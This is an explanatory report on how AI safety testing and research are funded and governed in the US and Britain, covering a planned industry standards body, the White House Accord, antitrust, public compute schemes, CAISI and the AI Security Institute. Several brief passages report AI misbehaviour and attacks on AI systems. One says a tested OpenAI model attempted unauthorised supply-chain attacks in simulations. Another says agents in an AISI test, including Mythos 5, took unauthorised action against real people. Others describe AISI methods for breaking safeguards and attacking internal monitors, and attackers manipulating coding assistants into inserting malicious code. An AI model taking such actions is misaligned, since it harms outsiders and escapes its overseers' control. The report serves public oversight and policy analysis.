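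Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more specific proposal in the same month, calling for a standards body, with the industry paying for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the standards body without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support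 within the Trump administration.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting, gives the most detailed account of the plan. The new body would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. A working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom had not yet been approached.

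The working group had not yet settled who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. Some of its members thought the US government's testing centre, which already does part of this work, lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models. To run its own tests, the body would need staff, compute and a steady income, whereas it could write standards with only a small office while each developer continued paying for its own tests.

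This makes Hassabis's point about funding the most important part of the proposal. A written standard is fairly cheap to produce, but a large testing programme needs many chips and specialists. The companies have not said how they would share the cost. If they paid in proportion to the compute they use, the largest developer would pay the most, and would also have the most influence if votes depended on contributions. Equal payments would avoid that but would be hardest for the smallest member to afford.

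The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members' fees, that regulates American brokerage firms. It can fine or expel a firm. Those powers are effective because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so an expelled firm loses much of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

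The planned AI body would have neither of these features. An AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave and go on selling its models. Stan notes that the companies have not set out any powers of enforcement. They could create some by contract, for example by requiring members to pay a deposit that they would forfeit after a serious breach. Customers, insurers or cloud companies might also insist on a certificate from the body, though a demand from cloud companies would put no pressure on Google or Meta.

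Creating another organisation may also achieve less than its founders hope. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum believed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new bodies, whether or not these solve the problem. The Forum's history gives some support to that view. It has had a mandate to support standards since 2023, yet three of its four founders are now building a separate organisation to do so.

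### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

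1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody corrects the faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and sees that the company acts on them.

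The Accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves open turning its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic considered it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

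Several signatories had already promised much of this. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, says Anthropic and OpenAI had previously committed to independent evaluators. The Trump administration may have changed more than the companies did. It had distrusted the groups best able to do such reviews because of their links with effective altruism, a movement in which many supporters favour slower AI development.

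All four layers operate within each company, and the auditor reports its findings to that company's board. The Accord therefore asks for six separate safety systems and no common one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations. The Accord also sets up no joint fund for research or testing. The only shared element is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practice.

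Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are three of the five largest owners of AI compute, and none of them signed the document. That makes sense because it is about developing models safely, but most of the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made no promise under it.

Officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports a timetable from the White House's statement. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by that January date to review its compliance. The deadlines will at least let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, but won't help them judge the auditor's quality.

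Few organisations can examine the most advanced models, and a team working inside one lab is not available to the others. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month may therefore struggle to find them. Joint funding to train more auditors would help every signatory, but the Accord leaves each company to find its own.

### Does safety cooperation break antitrust law?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Amodei has called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" together, but has acknowledged that such an agreement might be illegal. He wants the US government to issue "a narrow waiver" for safety discussions. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the three companies don't need a waiver to work together on safety, Business Today reports.

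A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they seem to mean different kinds of cooperation. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. They usually weigh the benefits of joint research and technical standards against any harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous virology knowledge leaves each company free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge, so the legal risk looks small. The AI Safety Fund has been paying for such tests since 2024.

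An agreement to slow down is much more exposed to antitrust challenges. Under Gan's common rule, for example, every lab would cut its capability research to the same low share of compute. Customers would get better models later, which is close to the harm alleged in the lawsuit. The companies could argue that the agreement prevents a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court has generally refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it rejected the engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

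Standards can fall between these two cases. Suppose members agree not to release a model until an approved auditor has tested it. This is an ordinary product standard if there are enough auditors and the test takes a week, but it delays every new model if only one team can do the test and the queue lasts six months. A shortage of testing capacity could therefore turn a lawful standard into something that looks like a limit on output.

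The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's promise of regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, and that this could be its most important effect. That seems optimistic, because the Accord has no legal weight and a president's approval does not stop private parties or state governments from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court decided that oil companies gained no immunity from officials' knowledge or tacit approval of their scheme. The Accord might make the federal government less likely to sue, but that is much weaker protection than an exemption from Congress.

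Congress has given companies some antitrust protection for cooperation that falls short of slowing AI development. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case over it. AI companies could use this protection now for pooled safety research. Fear of antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why they have no agreement on the pace of development, but not for why the AI Safety Fund is small.

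### The charge of a cartel

Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than the three founders, has called the planned standards body a cartel, The Straits Times reports. The worry is that large companies will write rules that suit themselves and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Safety tests can have this effect even if nobody intends it, because they cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $5 million test programme would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but 5% of the revenue of a startup with $100 million in sales. A rule that requires companies to monitor how customers use a model is also easy for OpenAI to follow but nearly impossible for developers of open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

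Smaller firms have also been excluded recently. The government met the leading AI companies in August 2026 to discuss rules for advanced models, and Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

The founders can reply that their rules are for the most capable models, so most small developers would be exempt. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but they could face the standards later if their models became capable enough. This reduces the immediate burden on them but only partly answers the objection, because the body itself would set the capability threshold, and a company outside it would have no vote on a rule that might apply to it the following year.

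Joint funding would be better. If the large companies paid for testing, as Hassabis proposed, a startup could have its model tested for little or nothing, and the standards body would lower the cost of entering the market. The large companies would have good reason to agree, since an accident at a small developer could bring strict regulation on all of them.

Cohere does not appear to object to common standards as such. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Six governments also signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and that other companies may still join. The Paris Call has no clear means of enforcement, which may have made it easier to sign.

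A fair standards body would probably need seats for small developers, open-model developers and people who don't sell AI. It would also have to publish its draft rules and allow appeals. These features would slow it down, and a small developer could use its vote to weaken an expensive but necessary rule. Outside members also matter because a body that treated every developer fairly could still set its standards to suit developers. The people a failed model would harm have no seat in the companies' working group, and they still wouldn't have one if the group granted a waiver or admitted more developers.

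## United States: donated compute and a voluntary testing centre

Governments can pay for safety research and testing on behalf of the people a failed AI model might harm. The US government does this on a small scale and relies heavily on the AI industry. Companies donate much of the compute it offers researchers and decide whether its testing centre may examine their models.

### How the National AI Research Resource works

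The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers outside the big companies access to compute, data, AI models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024 and runs it with 13 other agencies and 28 companies and non-profits. Researchers can apply for time on a supercomputer, credit with a cloud company or access to a model. Teachers, students and small businesses can apply too.

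NSF lists what each partner promised. Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. One partner offered a million hours of chip time, about what 114 chips supply in a year. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model. The Department of Energy contributed time on its Summit supercomputer, and NASA supplied datasets.

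NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with such resources in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, put NAIRR's capacity at roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents and judged that too little for the country's researchers. OpenAI alone was using about 350 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

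The NAIRR programme also has little basis in law. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked only for a study of whether such a resource was feasible. The Act does not guarantee the programme a budget, and companies contribute voluntarily.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single website for applicants, help users and coordinate the companies and agencies that supply resources. The award covers this work but not chips, so NAIRR will still need others to supply the compute.

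### How much of NAIRR's work concerns safety

One of NAIRR's four official goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. NSF's published totals don't separate work on this goal from the rest, so any estimate of its share has to rely on indirect evidence.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, and two of them concern safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, will let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. The other three projects identify farm pests, plan treatment for cervical cancer and test whether AI can untie knots.

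Two out of five is probably well above the true share, because agencies choose highlights for variety and appeal. The donations suggest a much lower share. Those with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, and the only one reserved for safety is up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, which is less than 2% of the total. This estimate is rough, since safety researchers can also apply for the general credits and some donors gave safety tools without stating their value.

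The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, runs a smaller pool that serves only safety research. Donations pay for its compute cluster, which researchers use for free. The Center reports that the cluster has supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers. That count overstates the cluster's effect, because some of the papers would have appeared anyway, with smaller experiments or on other machines. But any lab can use the published results, so the cluster is an unusually direct way to turn donated money into a public good. Someone has to decide which projects count as safety research, and the cluster's growth depends on donations.

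### The Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion

The largest donation of AI compute to American public research is for science in general. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to use AI to speed up research in energy, health, space and other fields. The Department of Energy oversees it, and more than 15 federal agencies now take part.

On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, but no cash, to the mission's consortium, through which agencies and companies work together. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, as MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports. AMP and Emerald AI pledged $100 million each, and Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron $50 million each.

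The Vanguard USA points out that the White House did not state when the companies will deliver, how the agencies will divide the credits or how their value was calculated. At a guessed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the whole $2.4 billion would keep about 110,000 chips running for one year, or 11,000 for ten, but part of the pledge is software. The total may also overlap with the $800 million in partner commitments that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July.

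Amazon has given more detail than the White House. It will provide up to $50 million in computing credits over three years and apply them to existing contracts with federal science agencies and their research partners. If an agency would have bought that computing anyway, the credit saves taxpayers money but adds no research.

### What a credit costs the giver

Like Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing, the Genesis credits probably cost the donors less than their stated value. How much less depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. Suppose a cloud company charges $3 for an hour on a chip and spends 50 cents on electricity and support. Giving a scientist that hour costs the company 50 cents if the chip would have been idle, because it has already paid for the chip, and $3 if a customer would have bought the hour.

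The donor's cost is lower still because an extra software licence costs almost nothing to issue and credits that expire unused cost nothing. Large customers also negotiate discounts, so a company that values its gift at list price overstates what it would have earned by selling it.

Credits are therefore cheap to give when chips are plentiful and expensive when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026. A donor that wants to limit its losses can offer off-peak hours or older chips, or decline to renew the credits. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge* notes that it is unclear how the companies will set capacity aside for scientists while demand and prices are so high. A summit pledge is not a contract, and credits granted under a signed agreement usually come with expiry dates and terms of use. OpenAI's own safety researchers could not get the chips they expected from the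 company's 2023 promise, and a university team has much less influence over OpenAI's budget than those researchers had.

The government can also end an arrangement. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both set out a six-month phase-out of government use of Anthropic's tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Seven months after the Pentagon's decision, Anthropic was a Genesis donor. A project that depends on one company's credits could lose them in a dispute unrelated to science.

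A credit is just as useful to a scientist who can spend it, even if it cost the donor little and the donor might later withdraw support. An experiment that needs a thousand chip-hours gives the same result whether those hours cost the donor $500 or $3,000. The low cost matters mainly when judging how much companies have sacrificed, and the risk of withdrawal matters mainly when deciding how much long-term research to build on their gifts.

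### CalCompute has no money yet

A state with its own chips would not depend on donors in this way. California took a first step towards this with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law mainly requires large AI developers to be open about their safety practices, but it also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable".

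The law provides for a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design the cluster, but it does not build or fund the cluster itself. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, four are technical experts, three represent workers' organisations, and three represent the public interest, for example as ethicists or consumer advocates. Their report to the Legislature is due by 1 January 2027. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report must analyse the cost, suggest sources of funding, and recommend how to govern the cluster and who may use it.

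The consortium cannot form until the Legislature appropriates money. The Legislature had appropriated none by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official list of reports due, shows the January deadline and no filing. Even if the report were delivered on time, the Legislature would still have to pay for the chips before the project could provide any compute.

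### Testing models before release

The federal government has done more to provide testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

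Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024. By the time of the new agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, where staff from other agencies can contribute knowledge that a private auditor would struggle to obtain.

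CAISI does this on a small budget of about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, made up of $10 million from Congress and its share of a federal technology loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, costed the tasks that the administration has assigned to CAISI, with one budget for a minimal centre and another for a centre able to do everything. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the administration's request for 2027, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the amounts in Congress.

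| Budget for CAISI | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | 10 |
| Total for 2026, including the loan | about 15 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | 20 |
| IFP's minimal centre | 26 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 28 |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | 84 |
| Amount favoured by the House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | about 100 |

Staff account for most of the cost. IFP estimates that a technical expert costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most 43. Compute accounts for only about $6 million of the $84 million budget. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

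OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This fits the theory of public goods, because a respected government test would help OpenAI show that its models are safe, and taxpayers would cover most of the cost.

### What CAISI cannot require

No law requires developers to submit models to CAISI, wait for the results or fix the faults that testers find. H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to start again. It would make the centre harder to abolish, but Transformer's account suggests it would mostly let CAISI continue its present work with more stability and a little more money.

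CAISI does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, which gives it an advantage over private evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that private evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest. But CAISI does depend on developers to supply the models, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop doing so. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund some of NIST's work, including CAISI's. The foundation would help with the shortage of money, but CAISI would lose part of its advantage over private evaluators if AI developers became large donors.

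How much CAISI's tests change is hard to tell. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published when they released GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported findings in confidence. Transformer also found that CAISI played only a peripheral part when the administration restricted Mythos and Fable, although CAISI seems to have tested one of those models just days earlier.

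### Results that the public cannot read

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let it publish where possible, arguing that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the whole field (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

The order turned CAISI's testing from a public good into something closer to a club good. When CAISI published an assessment, a rival lab, a hospital choosing a model or a foreign regulator could all use it. The tests cost taxpayers as much as before and can still make a model safer, but they now mainly benefit the government and the developer that gets the feedback. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals, but CAISI could withhold those details and still publish its overall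 conclusions.

CAISI still publishes some of its work. Its website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do tasks. Methods like these remain public goods. The bigger gap in what CAISI publishes is in results for the American models it sees before release.

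Some of the testing has moved to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026, called for a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government asks developers to provide these models up to 30 days before selected partners get them, but this scheme is also voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The White House also completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

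The White House has also taken closer control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November CAISI's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, and it had no permanent director. Supporters think this could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry. So far the critics have more evidence. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic.

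### Does public compute pay for safety or for suppliers?

Critics can fairly object that public compute mostly supports ordinary science and the companies that supply it. A better fusion reactor, for example, would not make AI safer. Scientists who learn to work with one company's chips and software are likely to buy them later. PYMNTS, a business news site, says the Genesis Mission makes today's cloud companies and chipmakers gatekeepers of federally backed compute. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that companies took part in more of the mission's first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did.

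Defenders of public compute reply that without it, outsiders cannot check AI companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or commission from evaluators they choose. Nagar and Eaves explain that universities can't simply buy the chips, because universities earn little from the public goods they produce.

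This reply is strongest for open models. With enough chips, a university team can repeat a developer's published experiments, retrain an open model to look for hidden behaviour and study its internal workings, all without asking permission. For a closed model, the main obstacle is access. A university with 5,000 H100s could send questions to ChatGPT but couldn't look inside it unless OpenAI agreed. CAISI can get deeper access to closed models, but only while the developers cooperate, and it cannot freely publish what it learns.

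The objection therefore holds for the Genesis Mission, whose purpose is general science, and for most of NAIRR. But NAIRR could do much more for safety without expanding. Reserving a tenth of its capacity would give safety researchers about 500 H100-equivalents, and NSF could require every team that uses them to publish its results. The European Union's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, already asks companies that use its machines to do this. A government can set such conditions more easily on machines it owns, because donors of computing power can attach conditions of their own.

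## Britain: public supercomputers and the AI Security Institute

The British state has bought AI supercomputers, so no donor can take them back. It also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), a larger counterpart of CAISI that tests models and funds research. But the supercomputers have a tiny fraction of the computing power that private owners have, and AISI needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models.

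### The AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of supercomputers that researchers and smaller companies in Britain can use for free. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, justifies it by citing an "acute under-provision of specialised public compute". As with NAIRR, the economic case is that universities earn too little from published findings to buy the chips themselves.

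The largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. The government will have spent about £350 million or more on the two by 2030. In January 2026 it announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold with AMD chips, according to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, from the science and technology department (DSIT), which the government broke up in July 2026. Four more public machines, for research of all kinds, will cost £76 million, according to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*. The government has also committed an extra £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

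Applicants have used three routes. The table shows how many chips each allowance would keep running day and night, and its value at about £3.13 an hour. That rate comes from DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders*, which values 160,000 hours at over £500,000.

| Route | Intended for | Chip-hours | Chips running nonstop | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | first-time users and trials of new code | up to 10,000 in 3 months | 5 | £31,000 |
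| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 in 3 months | 9 | £63,000 |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | larger research projects | 50,000–150,000 in 6 months | 11–34 | £156,000–£469,000 |

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that about two-fifths of surveyed users credited AIRR with a new innovation, product or service. The project count is firmer evidence than the survey, because people who receive free computing time are likely to speak well of it. The evaluation found that capacity met demand during the period it covered, but that there have been signs of a shortage since. Sovereign AI, a government venture fund, now gives start-ups time on the same machines.

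### What fits on 5,448 chips

Each GH200 contains one H100-generation processor, so Isambard-AI counts as roughly 5,448 H100-equivalents. That is 0.11% of Google's 5 million, which could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in under ten hours.

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. On those assumptions, training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 33,000 chip-hours, which an Innovator grant would cover. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than a month. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, which would take Isambard-AI about a year and a half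 with no other users.

Much safety research doesn't involve training a large model from scratch. University teams can experiment on open models without a developer's permission, often with only a few dozen chips. For *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and heard that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters. Isambard-AI is big enough for that, but too small to train several frontier-scale models by different methods and compare their safety.

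Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 chips, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Growing twentyfold in five years means growing 1.8-fold a year, while the world's capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year. If private capacity keeps growing at a similar rate, Britain could meet its target and still have a smaller share of the world total.

Demand forecasts give the government little help in choosing a size. Salmon reports an estimate by another consultancy, Technopolis, that demand for AI compute will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting today's figure would take about 4 million H100s running around the clock, at least a quarter of all those working in the world at the end of 2025, so it is hard to believe as an estimate for Britain. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand, but Isambard-AI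 can supply at most 48 million hours a year, or about 0.1% of 33 billion. The 15% probably reflects the consultancy's survey, which overrepresented users of the national machines.

### American chips, ageing machines and unclear aims

Davies and Vipra warn that public compute can end up strengthening the companies that already dominate the market. Some of their interviewees pointed out that a government that insists on AI hardware has fewer suppliers to choose from, and so less bargaining power. The British government is addressing this by buying from more than one supplier. DSIT argued that the AMD chips at Cambridge would make the country's computing more resilient by diversifying its technology. They reduce the dependence on Nvidia, but Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026), a Russian trade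 report, describes a plan to spend $1 billion on a supercomputer with British chips, which would diversify supply further if built.

The machines also become outdated quickly. In a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. According to Davies and Vipra, traditional procurement of research computers often took more than five years, enough time for several generations of AI chips to appear. They recommend fixing long-term targets and budgets but keeping the choice of hardware flexible. The twentyfold target and the Cambridge upgrade roughly follow that advice. The machines' age harms safety research less than their fall in the rankings would indicate, because older chips can still run small experiments.

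Budgets may be the bigger danger. The government paused plans for an exascale supercomputer (10^18 calculations a second), estimated to cost £900 million. It later promised a new machine in Edinburgh, after a long argument with its predecessor over whether anyone had ever set the money aside. Public ownership protects researchers if a donor changes their mind, but they still depend on the government's spending decisions.

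AIRR's aims include "safer AI" alongside more science, a skilled workforce and wider use of AI, according to the contract notice for its evaluation, reproduced in BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. The access guidance stresses innovation and economic growth, and none of the three access routes is specifically for safety research. The guidance's two general conditions are that a project takes place in Britain and aims to deliver benefits there. A start-up can meet both with a product whose workings it keeps secret.

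Davies and Vipra suggest that governments explore attaching conditions to public compute, and found that open publication is among the most common conditions already in use. Requiring open publication would suit AIRR's safety projects as well as NAIRR's. The British government's clearest provision for safety is giving AISI priority on AIRR's machines.

### A public tester with voluntary access

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public compute. That funding is about $88 million, slightly more than the Institute for Progress thought a fully equipped American centre would need. The government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard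 against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget to £106 million.

AISI tests leading models before their release, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and it has signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers get free government testing, as they do from CAISI, and AISI also finds weaknesses they want to know about. In 2026 it described an automated method for breaking through the safeguards of the best-defended models, and it has attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems.

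AISI's voluntary access to models could become slower. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the US executive order of June 2026 would put American officials ahead of every other trusted partner. Most of the developers AISI needs are American, so the US government may influence when AISI sees their models.

Much of AISI's output is free for anyone to use. Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models, has been open since 2024. Another tool, optstop, ends a test once the result is precise enough, which saves compute for whoever is paying. The AI Security Institute also publishes findings about named American models. In September 2026, three months after the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain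 attack tampers with software that other people rely on.)

During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents under AISI's control took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, and tightened its security. It acknowledged that more work remained. A public tester can endanger outsiders just as a company can, so it needs its own safeguards and outside scrutiny.

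AISI's independence may also come under pressure. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Being closer to the prime minister could give AISI's warnings more weight, but officials who want to promote AI may find them inconvenient. There is little sign of interference so far, since AISI published both the GPT-6 Astra results and the account of its own incident after the move.

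### Why good tests keep getting more expensive

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic argument for public spending on tests. In their model, a test score *s* is

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*,

where *q* is the AI model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, *ε* is random error and *B* is the test's validity. If validity halves, the random error in the score doubles.

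A question makes a test more valid the better it separates the best models. Questions that all of those models get right, or all get wrong, add nothing, and a question that has leaked into training data adds less than a fresh one. A fixed test therefore becomes less valid as models improve. Models scored above the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, less than eighteen months after its release.

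Replacement questions have to be harder than the old ones, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster than its difficulty. Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This gap supports the idea that the necessary skills are scarce, but the data come from one company and don't measure the cost of a good test. The assumption may also hold less well if AI models learn to write and check hard questions for each other.

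Compute is a second rising cost. AISI found that AI agents can do more when tests allow them more compute, so a low-budget test can make a dangerous model look safe. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

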